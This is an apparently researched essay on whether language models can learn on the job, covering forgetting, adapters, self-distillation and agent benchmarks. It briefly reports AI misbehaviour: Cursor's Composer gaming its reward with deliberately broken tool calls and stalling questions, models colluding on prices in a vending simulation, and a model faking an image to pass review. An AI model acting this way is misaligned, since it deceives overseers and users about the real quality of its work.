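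An experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues shows why. A network had to label pictures of even digits with any even digit. If it already labels a picture of a 4 as "4", reinforcement learning that rewards any even answer doesn't push it to change. Imitation training may instead teach it to answer "0", which is equally correct but much further from what it would have done. They found that the distance between the old and new models' answers on the new task predicted how much a model forgot. When they designed imitation data to keep that distance as small as possible, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) concludes from a simplified mathematical model that correct examples can also cause forgetting if they teach an unnecessary style.

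The drawback of reinforcement learning is that rewards carry little information. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel accepts that models learn less per example from reinforcement learning than from imitation, but suggests that this may be an advantage, since reinforcement learning changes the model only as much as success requires. For new facts, however, learning so little per example is a serious limit. A model that has never heard of an author will hardly ever guess her deadline, so there will rarely be a correct guess to reward.

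| Method | What the update changes | Forgetting in tests | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Any weight | Severe after narrow training | Needs replay or very careful data |
| LoRA | Small added matrices | Less than full fine-tuning, but still severe | Limited room for new knowledge |
| Sparse memory | A few hundred slots at a time | Slight | Needs special layers; tests used small models |
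| Reinforcement learning | Any weight, but answers stay close to the old ones | Slight | Teaches few new facts |

Methods that don't use gradients have not solved the problem either. In *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues studied one that tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that work best. It needs less memory than ordinary training but also causes forgetting.

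### Models built to update themselves

The models in Saka's tests were not trained to use weights that change as they process text. Other designs include this training. Titans (2025) has a memory module that learns during pre-training how to update itself, and end-to-end test-time training (2025) trains the whole model to benefit from its own updates. Saka notes that such designs have improved retrieval after tens of billions of tokens of training, so the failures in the table are not inherent in updating weights.

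Learning on the job requires more than better recall of a long document. Someone would have to save the updated weights after each session and keep building on them for months, and forgetting would become a problem again.

A November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues goes further. It describes a model with 27 billion weights that can choose which of them to change, according to Downes (2026) in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. The researchers had the model repair a broken version of itself, and larger models were better at this. Downes thinks the paper could mark a turning point. But a repair restores an ability the model had before, whereas an editor's assistant would have to build up a new one.

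### What Cursor learned from its users

Cursor, which Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, reports now has the name Grok Build, has the best-documented weight updates in a working product. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and silence earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

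0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version and collect the data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, and most of the improvement came from leaving out unwanted suggestions.

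Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has a broader job and gained less from frequent retraining. Jackson and colleagues report that, in tests, the share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the drop in editing and changed the reward.

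An editor's assistant could cheat in the same way. If its reward depended on how few of its changes the editor reversed, it could score very well by changing almost nothing.

### Why personal weights cost more to run

Cursor's users all share the same updated weights. Giving each user separate weights would require much more memory reading and storage. For each new token, the hardware has to read the model's weights from memory, which for Llama 3 70B means 140 GB. If the provider runs 50 users' requests together, one read serves all of them, which works out to 2.8 GB per user. If each user had a fully fine-tuned copy, the hardware would have to read 140 GB for every user and store 7 TB in all.

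LoRA avoids most of this overhead because users can share the original weights and each have a small adapter, made up of the matrices B and A for each layer. With the settings O'Neill and colleagues used, an adapter for Llama 3 70B would take up about 414 MB, about as much as the KV cache for 1,300 tokens. Fifty adapters would add only 15% to the data the hardware reads.

Other costs remain:

- The provider has to run training for every user. Abdi and colleagues mention the large memory needs of ordinary training as one obstacle to learning after deployment. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3 70B would typically take over 1 TB, although training an adapter takes much less.
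- Each update changes the keys and values that the model computes, so the provider has to process a cached style manual again. Users with different adapters can't share that cache at all.
- An adapter fits only the model it trained with. When a new model comes out, the provider has to train every adapter again, whereas a file of notes can simply move across.

At least one company has accepted these drawbacks. Engram's *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (2026) states that the company trains models for individual users and updates them when information changes. The paper also offers a way to predict how large an adapter each data set needs, which matters because larger adapters store less per weight. *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (O'Neill and Partridge, 2026) argues that continual learning has greater drawbacks for more general models. A model that only edits books has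 fewer other abilities to protect, so a publishing house might be better off with a specialised model.

### Is it safer to keep the weights fixed?

In February 2026, Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat that fixed weights have made it easier to keep AI aligned, meaning that it behaves as people intend, because agents stay the same even if they meet a million different situations. Anthropic was working on letting models learn on the job, but he said this would create new alignment problems and doubted that it was necessary. He thought developers might make AI safe partly by doing without such learning, perhaps under an international agreement.

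AI researcher Stephanie Chan argues in her lecture *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single model that doesn't change. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* warns that this assumption could fail soon, because learning in the weights may be closer than most people think.

Forgetting makes the problem worse because a model can lose its safety training along with other abilities, as *Forgetting in Language Models* points out. A provider with 10,000 personal adapters that changed weekly would need 10,000 rounds of tests a week to know that each was still safe. Cursor tests each new version of Composer, but it discovered the model's avoidance of risky edits only by monitoring real use.

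If a model's weights stay frozen and it saves what it learns as written notes, the model in service is still the one that was tested, and people can read what it has learned since. But notes also change behaviour. Developers may test an assistant with an empty memory, and six months later it may be running with thousands of lines of notes that no tester has seen. If a thousand booking agents shared a mistaken note about dates, they could all book the wrong day, even though their weights are the ones that passed the tests.

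Frozen weights also don't guarantee a readable memory. A trained cache, like those in *Cartridges*, leaves the weights unchanged but is no easier to read than the weights. Notes are safer because they are kept as text. A tester can load an assistant's notes into the original model, rerun the usual tests, and delete a suspicious line to see whether the behaviour changes.

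## Can lessons learned in context be moved into the weights?

Developers can move some lessons from context into the weights by training a model to behave without the context as it did when the context was present. This is called consolidation. Small models have learned new skills this way with little forgetting. But the model has to learn the right lesson in context first, and a wrong lesson is harder to remove from the weights than from a note.

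### Learn quickly, then consolidate

Dorovatas and colleagues treat context and weights as two stages of one process, whereas much of the debate treats them as alternatives. They draw on complementary learning systems, a theory of human memory that James McClelland and two co-authors proposed in 1995. According to this theory, the hippocampus learns fast and stores separate episodes, while the cortex learns slowly and picks up what many episodes have in common. The brain replays stored episodes, often during sleep, so the cortex can learn from new experiences without losing old knowledge.

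Their proposed system has a core model, a working memory (the context) and a long-term memory. While it works with people, its weights stay fixed and it learns only through the two memories. In occasional idle periods, it replays what it has stored and trains the core model on it. This training is meant to improve the model's general skills, so the system can then compress or delete some of the stored episodes. The editor's rule about numbers would take effect immediately in the conversation, a saved note would preserve it over the weekend, and training on months of corrected chapters would eventually change the model's weights.

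Dorovatas and colleagues expect such infrequent updates to cause less forgetting than constant ones, but their paper is a proposal. The brain's success with two systems doesn't show that a language model can do the same, because that depends on the training method.

### On-policy self-distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. In self-distillation both are the same model, but only the teacher has the context in its prompt. *On-policy* means the student trains on its own answers. According to *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), earlier versions of the idea trained models to follow a fixed text, such as a constitution or a persona, without having it in the prompt.

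Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, give the teacher a worked example for each task:

1. The student receives a task without the example and writes an answer.
2. The teacher receives the same task with the example. It reads the student's answer and, at each point, calculates how likely every possible next token is.
3. Training changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

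The difference at each point is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ s(v) ln( s(v) / t(v) )

where s(v) is the student's probability for token v, t(v) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two agree. Training minimises the average over the student's answers.

Suppose the assistant is about to write how many chapters a book has. Without the editor's rule, it is equally likely to write "seven" or "7", but with the rule in context it is much more likely to write "seven".

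| Token | Student | Teacher | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| seven | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) = −0.29 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.80 |
| Sum | | | 0.51 nats |

A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04. Shenfeld and colleagues got better results from the reverse calculation, which weights each token by the teacher's probability and gives 0.37 for the student before training.

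The teacher can't simply be the latest version of the student, because small errors then feed back into training. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) taught a model a box-pushing puzzle. It reached 53.9% accuracy with a frozen teacher, but 18.8% with one that changed along with the student. Shenfeld and colleagues use a running average of the student's weights as the teacher, so it changes more slowly than the student.

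### Why not train on the transcript?

A simpler method would be to train the model to predict every token of the session. Patel objects, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, that people don't get better at a job by recalling each day word for word. Ordinary training on the transcript of an afternoon's editing would make the model more likely to produce the file names, the pleasantries and the assistant's "7 chapters" from before the correction. In self-distillation, the divergence is near zero wherever the context doesn't change the model's prediction, so training mostly affects tokens such as "seven".

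Self-distillation also needs no reward, and it gives feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning may give only one reward for a whole attempt. One weakness Patel mentions is that after the student makes a mistake, the rest of its answer follows from that mistake, so the teacher's feedback on the rest is no longer very useful. The teacher could instead rewrite the answer from the mistake onward.

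Training on the student's own answers seems to matter. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a student on the teacher's answers instead, it did better than with ordinary fine-tuning but worse than with the full method.

### New skills and new facts

Shenfeld and colleagues taught three skills to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They compared self-distillation with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the worked examples. They also measured the model's average score on six tests of general ability, which was 65.5 before training.

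| Skill | Before training | After imitation | After self-distillation | General ability after imitation | General ability after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Using software tools | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

When one model learned the three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones with self-distillation, but with imitation each skill declined as soon as training on the next began.

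The method also worked for facts. The researchers tested it on about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had never seen. After self-distillation, the model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, close to the 91% it scored with the right article in its context. Training on the articles' text alone gave 9%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, self-distillation scored 98% and imitation scored 80%.

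However, the teacher saw a prepared answer to each question as well as the article. When it saw only the article, the result fell from 89% to 75%. Self-distillation also took about four times as long as imitation. The model was taught only three skills, each from a prepared set of examples, with about 20,000 for medicine. The publishing house has ordinary user conversations instead, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from those to future work.

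Ye and colleagues tested something closer to learning on the job. Their model attempted 30 problems and wrote general lessons from its attempts without seeing the correct answers. The researchers then trained those lessons into its weights while it practised on other problems.

| Task | No lessons | Lessons in context | Lessons in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Qwen3-8B) | 75.0% | 77.6% | 79.7% |
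| Frozen Lake, a navigation game (Qwen3-1.7B) | 6.3% | 20.2% | 26.5% |

The extra practice may explain why the trained models beat the ones that read the lessons. The scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers kept whichever version of each model did best on the test. Still, the experiment shows that an agent's notes can be useful training material. Complete records of earlier attempts, when placed in context, lowered this model's mathematics score from 75.1% to 70.5%.

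### Models that write their own training material

Another approach is to have the model rewrite new information in a form that is easier to learn from. In SEAL, the system introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), the model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. A training run then stores these statements in a LoRA adapter.

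A second, outer loop teaches the model to write better statements. For each passage, the model writes several lists, and the researchers train a separate copy of the model on each. They test every copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage, then train the model to write lists like the one that improved the answers most. After two rounds of 50 passages each, SEAL's statements worked about as well as those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

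| What the model trained on | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own statements, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own statements, after the outer loop | 47.0% |

SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds to test one list, and somebody has to supply questions for every passage. It also forgets earlier passages as it learns new ones, because its reward depends only on the current passage.

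Wang and colleagues tried to correct this in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*. Their model picks which of its own layers to update, up to ten at a time, instead of writing the training material. The reward counts forgetting as well as learning:

reward = accuracy on the current passage − λ × average loss of accuracy on earlier passages

Suppose λ = 1 and an update lets the model answer 40% of questions about a new passage, but lowers its accuracy on one earlier passage by 10 points and leaves its accuracy on another unchanged. The average loss is 5 points, so the reward is 35.

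The researchers then updated models on 100 passages in a row. Accuracy right after each update shows how well a model learned the passage, and accuracy at the end shows how much it kept.

| Method | Right after each update | On earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's method, applied repeatedly | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Chosen layers, no penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
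| Chosen layers, with the penalty | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

The penalty clearly helped, but by the end even the best model showed less knowledge of the passages than one that had never trained on them. Choosing which layers to update preserved barely more knowledge than always updating the last ten.

The method looked better on long documents. On documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, it answered 42.3% of questions correctly, compared with 38.0% when the model had the whole document in its context. But the test used only 40 documents, so the difference amounts to fewer than two documents.

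### Turning a document into an adapter

All these methods need a training run for each new lesson. A hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network, can avoid this by reading a document and producing an adapter directly. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 3.2 million texts. Given a text, it produces an adapter that lets a model answer questions about that text much as it would with the text in context.

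Producing an adapter takes less than a second, while ordinary consolidation takes 40 seconds or more. On questions about short passages, the model reached 82.5% of the score it got by reading them. On two of three sets of longer documents, it reached only about half the score it got by reading them.

A newer system still scores well below a model that reads the passage. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 46.3 on short passages, compared with 71.1 when the model reads the passage and 15.1 when it has neither passage nor adapter. When questions require combining several facts, the scores are 28.7, 65.2 and 20.7 respectively, so the system loses most of the benefit of reading.

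An adapter can also interfere with unrelated work. When Charakorn and colleagues made one from the sentence "You are a useful assistant", the model's score on general questions fell by about half. They suspect that the hypernetwork had learned to treat every question as being about the document, because all its training questions were. A publishing house could use such an adapter so that its assistant doesn't have to reread the style manual with every request, but for now the assistant would follow the manual better by reading it.

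### Rehearsal in simulations

Patel's precedent for "dreaming", in which a model practices in simulations of a user's work, is EfficientZero. This game-playing system rehearses dozens of simulated games for every step it takes in a real one. He thinks it would probably beat a human beginner at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had spent two hours with it. A language model might likewise get much more practice out of a little real experience.

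He calls this idea much more speculative than self-distillation, because the world is far harder to simulate than a game. An editor's assistant, for example, would need to practice with a simulated editor that reacts as the real one does. If the assistant built the simulation from its own notes, the simulation would have the same gaps as the notes, and practice could teach the assistant to please the simulated editor but not the real one.

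### Mistakes and private information

Self-distillation trains a model on the teacher's predictions without checking whether they are right. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the standard method treats those predictions as the complete solution rather than only as a guide to the direction of the update. If the booking agent has wrongly noted that "03/05/2027" means 3 May on every site, consolidation would train that mistake into its weights, and deleting the note afterwards would not remove it.

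Students also copy harmless quirks. Some of Shenfeld and colleagues' models began answers with phrases like "Based on the text" when they had no text, because they had learned from a teacher that did. Leaving the first few tokens out of the training largely fixed this.

Testing lessons before training on them helps. When Ye and colleagues tried out each set of lessons on new problems and trained only on the best, accuracy at Frozen Lake rose from 26.5% to 38.3%. But this kind of test is harder for an editor's assistant, whose work has no score like a game's. In the weekly approval that Patel imagines, the user would also approve any mistakes they had missed. A developer should therefore keep the old weights and the original records, so that it can go back and retrain without the bad lesson.

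Private information is a similar problem. If models learn from all their users at once, as Patel expects, one author's contract terms could end up in weights that rival publishers also use. They would be hard to delete because many items share the same weights, as Dorovatas and colleagues point out.

One precaution is to move only general lessons into the weights. Ye and colleagues told their model to write widely applicable insights and leave out details of the particular problem, though they did this to make the lessons more useful. Keeping only general lessons would exclude the company-specific knowledge that Patel most wants models to learn. A separate adapter for each publishing house could hold that knowledge, at extra cost.

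### The teacher sets the limit

If a context doesn't change the model's predictions, the divergence is zero and there is nothing to consolidate. In the tool-use task, there was a lot to consolidate: Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of problems alone and all of them as the teacher, with worked examples in context. The 3-billion-weight version was worse at learning from examples, and its self-distillation results were worse than those from imitation. Self-distillation beat imitation by 4 points with 7 billion weights and by 7 points with 14 billion. Today's leading models should therefore be much better teachers.

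Shenfeld and colleagues also had trouble using the method to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length before answering. Consolidation is better at preserving what a model can already do with help than at teaching it a new way of working.

So consolidation doesn't settle the disagreement between Patel and Amodei. If a model can learn an editor's taste from a week of rewritten paragraphs, consolidation could preserve that progress and free the context for the next week. If it can't learn her taste in context, self-distillation has nothing useful to train on. Even if it can, the weekly gains would have to add up over months. Shenfeld and colleagues' model kept three skills learned in a row, but Wang and colleagues' model lost much of what it had learned over 100 short passages.

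## Which work gets done without learning in the weights?

Consolidation is still mostly a research method, so AI agents have done nearly all their work so far with weights that stayed fixed throughout the job. By late 2026, such agents could complete about two fifths of a varied set of freelance projects and could learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. They have done much worse at running real businesses, even for a few days.

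### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on freelance platforms. The projects include ring designs, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis, and half took the professional more than 11.5 hours. An agent gets the written brief and the client's files. Three people then vote on whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

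| Agent or model | Share of projects completed |
|---|---|
| Manus, the best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The second, third and fourth scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last four come from Anthropic. The best result rose from 6 projects to about 99 in thirteen months.

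However, Mazeika and colleagues chose projects that don't require learning on the job. The professionals supplied the briefs and files, and the researchers checked that these contained everything an agent would need. They left out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. An agent also never gets a second project from the same client, so even a score of 100% wouldn't show that it could learn a client's taste over six months.

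The failures in 2025 had little to do with learning either. Evaluators found 45.6% of the agents' deliverables to be of poor quality, 35.7% incomplete and 17.6% corrupt or unusable. One video lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Knowing the client better would not have prevented that. This fits Greenblatt's view that when a model does a job badly, the cause is often general weakness.

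The length of a project doesn't seem to matter much either. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates were no lower on projects that had taken professionals longer. Models could produce digital art in minutes that takes a person hours, but they failed at some jobs a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

### Learning a game within a session

ARC-AGI-3 requires learning because nobody tells the model the rules. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what the model sees: a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed actions. *VISTA* (2026) explains that the levels of a game share basic mechanics but add new objects or constraints, so a player has to use what it learned on one level in the next.

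The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people playing for the first time, and later levels count for more. A model that solves a level by extensive trial and error therefore gets little credit. This comes close to measuring sample efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes its subject as efficiency at acquiring new skills.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
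|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The first two scores come from Zeng and colleagues, and the GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The last three rows come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

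ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept track of each game in its own compact notation, recording where objects were and the required order of moves.

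By this measure, a model with frozen weights can learn something new as efficiently as a person, but ARC Prize does not regard that as proof of AGI. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He expected the model to do best where it can check its answers and to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

### What the adapted setup changed

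Models usually reason privately before each action. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness discards this reasoning after every move, so the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol had to interpret the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model could no longer see its early moves.

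OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarized old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with both the standard harness and the adapted one, using the same weights. The gap was widest when the model reasoned only briefly before each move: it scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapted one. With the standard harness, Astra evidently struggled mostly because it lost conclusions it had already reached.

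According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defended the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies' models. OpenAI replied that its own products use the two settings. Both setups are informative about learning on the job. The adapted one resembles a long session in which the assistant still has its earlier thinking. The standard one is closer to a new session in which the assistant has only the notes it wrote in an earlier one, and even Astra did considerably worse with that setup.

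### Long games and a simulated shop

A game of Pokémon takes far longer than one of these puzzles. Earlier Claude models needed an elaborate harness to play it, but Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots alone, without maps, navigation aids or extra game-state information. GPT-5.6 Sol also finished the game using only vision, although it scored just 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness.

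These runs show that a model can stay on course for a long time, but they are weaker evidence of learning. *FireRed* came out in 2004 and players have written many guides to it, so a model's training data probably covered much of the game. *Slay the Spire 2* is a better example because it appeared after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended. The model beat one of the game's randomised daily challenges, though it may have learned about the first game in the series during training.

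Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, is closer to a job. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year in which an agent runs a vending machine, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It has tools for writing notes and setting reminders, and a context of 69,000 tokens, which the harness trims automatically. The agent writes at least 60 million tokens over the year, so its context can hold only about 0.1% of its output at any time, and it has to write down anything it will need later.

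In the first version of the test, models handled single tasks well but strayed from the task over thousands of steps. The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations* describes how Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to falling profits by imagining a cybercrime and emailing the FBI.

Newer models do much better. In early 2026, according to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 ended the year with just over $8,000 on average and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. That figure isn't directly comparable, because three models were competing, could email one another and soon began to coordinate prices. All these results are well below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs has calculated a good strategy would make in a year.

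A final balance also doesn't show whether the agent got better at the job. An agent that priced its drinks sensibly from the first week could finish with more money than one that started badly and learned a lot. Measuring what an agent learned would require a matching run without notes, as in the tests of written memory.

### AI in charge of real businesses

There is little public evidence of how an AI performs in one role for months. In one of the closest cases, Andon Labs put Mona, an agent based on Gemini, in charge of a Stockholm café in April 2026. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona hired staff, arranged electricity and internet, and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. After about four weeks, the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setting up.

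Mona was good at setting up the café but bad at running it day to day. It ordered too much bread on some days and ordered too late on others. It also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought the limited context window was the cause, because Mona forgot past orders once they left the window.

Fixing that mistake doesn't require new weights. A list of past orders is easy to write down, and the harness could have put it into the context before each purchase. Judging how much bread a café will sell on a rainy Tuesday is a better test of learning, but four weeks is a short time to learn that, even for a person.

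A later test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, was even shorter. In it, models think up businesses and try to make a profit with real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses from 30 November, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Few human founders would turn a profit in 77 hours either, so the result provides very little evidence about what the models could learn in half a year.

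Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard it expects of employees. This result is harder to dismiss than the café example because Epoch AI's researchers work mostly with text, data and code. It fits Patel's argument that much of a job is specific to one employer, but it also fits Greenblatt's, since a model could fall short through poor judgement that background reading wouldn't fix. Repeating the tasks with a few months of Epoch AI's documents and corrections in context would help distinguish between these explanations.

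### Better use of context, or new weights?

Scores have risen for two different reasons. Developers have found better ways to run a given model, and they have also replaced the models.

On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's settings and 95.4% with a harness built by Zeng and colleagues, all with the same weights. They had the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and plan its moves inside it. The last score is somewhat inflated, because they reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. According to Faisal, another group won first prize for its paper in the ARC Prize competition by giving a model the complete history of a game and letting it search that history with code.

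New weights made just as much difference. With the standard setup, the score went from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra within about two months. Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many of the freelance projects as Fable 5.1.

The two causes of the earlier rise on those projects, from 2.5% to 15.8%, are hard to separate. The Center for AI Safety tested newer models and also gave them a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would.

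Retraining can also make a model better at learning from its context. When Anthropic gave models a file for notes in the original *Slay the Spire*, the file improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. The models' ability to write and use notes in their context came from training, so when a model with fixed weights learns well during a task, part of its success comes from earlier changes to those weights.

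### New releases as a slow form of learning

Anthropic released three versions of Fable between the middle of 2026 and November. Each version's weights stayed fixed, but a customer who always used the latest one had an assistant whose weights changed every few months. New versions can bring recent knowledge quite quickly. Claude Opus 5 has training data up to May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and Andon Labs had tested it in a simulated shop by the start of August.

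This is a kind of continual learning in which the developer does much of the work. It suits skills that many customers need, such as using a new programming library or producing a video of the right length. It doesn't help with the publishing house's rule about numbers or a laboratory's way of preparing slides, because the developer either never sees such things or has no reason to teach them to everyone.

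It also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even a carefully built test can lose its value as developers add training data that targets it. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still train it on similar ones. If the model then learns a new game quickly, the skill is real but comes partly from that training.

The publishing house could measure the two kinds of learning separately by giving the same new manuscript to three assistants after six months: the original model with its accumulated notes, the latest model without them, and the latest model with them. If the original model with notes did better than the latest model without them, six months of working with the editor would have helped more than the developer's improvements over the same period.

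### Which jobs suit a fixed model?

Whether a model with fixed weights can do a job seems to depend on whether the necessary knowledge is available in writing or quick for the model to discover, whether feedback comes soon enough to connect it with a particular decision, and whether someone, possibly the model, can put the skill into words, since notes can't hold anything else. The table roughly sorts some kinds of work by these conditions.

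| Work | Available knowledge | Feedback | Can the skill be put into words? | Results with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small unfamiliar game | None at first, but play reveals it | After every move | Yes, as rules | At or above human level |
| Fixing bugs in a well-documented program | Mostly in the code | Immediate, from tests | Mostly | Strong |
| Applying a house style | In the manual | Quick, if software flags mistakes | Mostly | Probably strong, if the rules reach the context |
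| A freelance project with a full brief | In the brief and files | Mainly the agent's own checks | It varies | About 41% of projects |
| Running a café | Partly in records | After days or weeks | Partly | Poor in the one trial |
| Editing videos for one channel | Little of it in writing | Slow, and hard to trace to one decision | Barely | Little evidence |
| Advising an election campaign | Little of it in writing | After months or years | Barely | Little evidence |

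Programming is near the top because, as Patel told Amodei, a codebase already works as a written memory. The work of Patel's video editor is near the bottom on all three counts. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) draws a related distinction between tasks and jobs. He thinks Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, but he stresses that such tasks are only one part of most jobs.

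Developers can move some jobs up the table by using an AI critic to give quick feedback. In the Center for AI Safety's tests, a critic agent quickly gave feedback that would have taken a real client days, and this improved the results. But a critic is useful only if its judgement is good. The center also built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with human evaluators on older models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't match its 3D model, which a judge can catch only by opening and inspecting the 3D file.

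Written knowledge is easier to supply because an employer can record more of its work. The third condition is the hardest to change, since an editor who can't explain why a paragraph sounds smug can only offer her corrections as examples.
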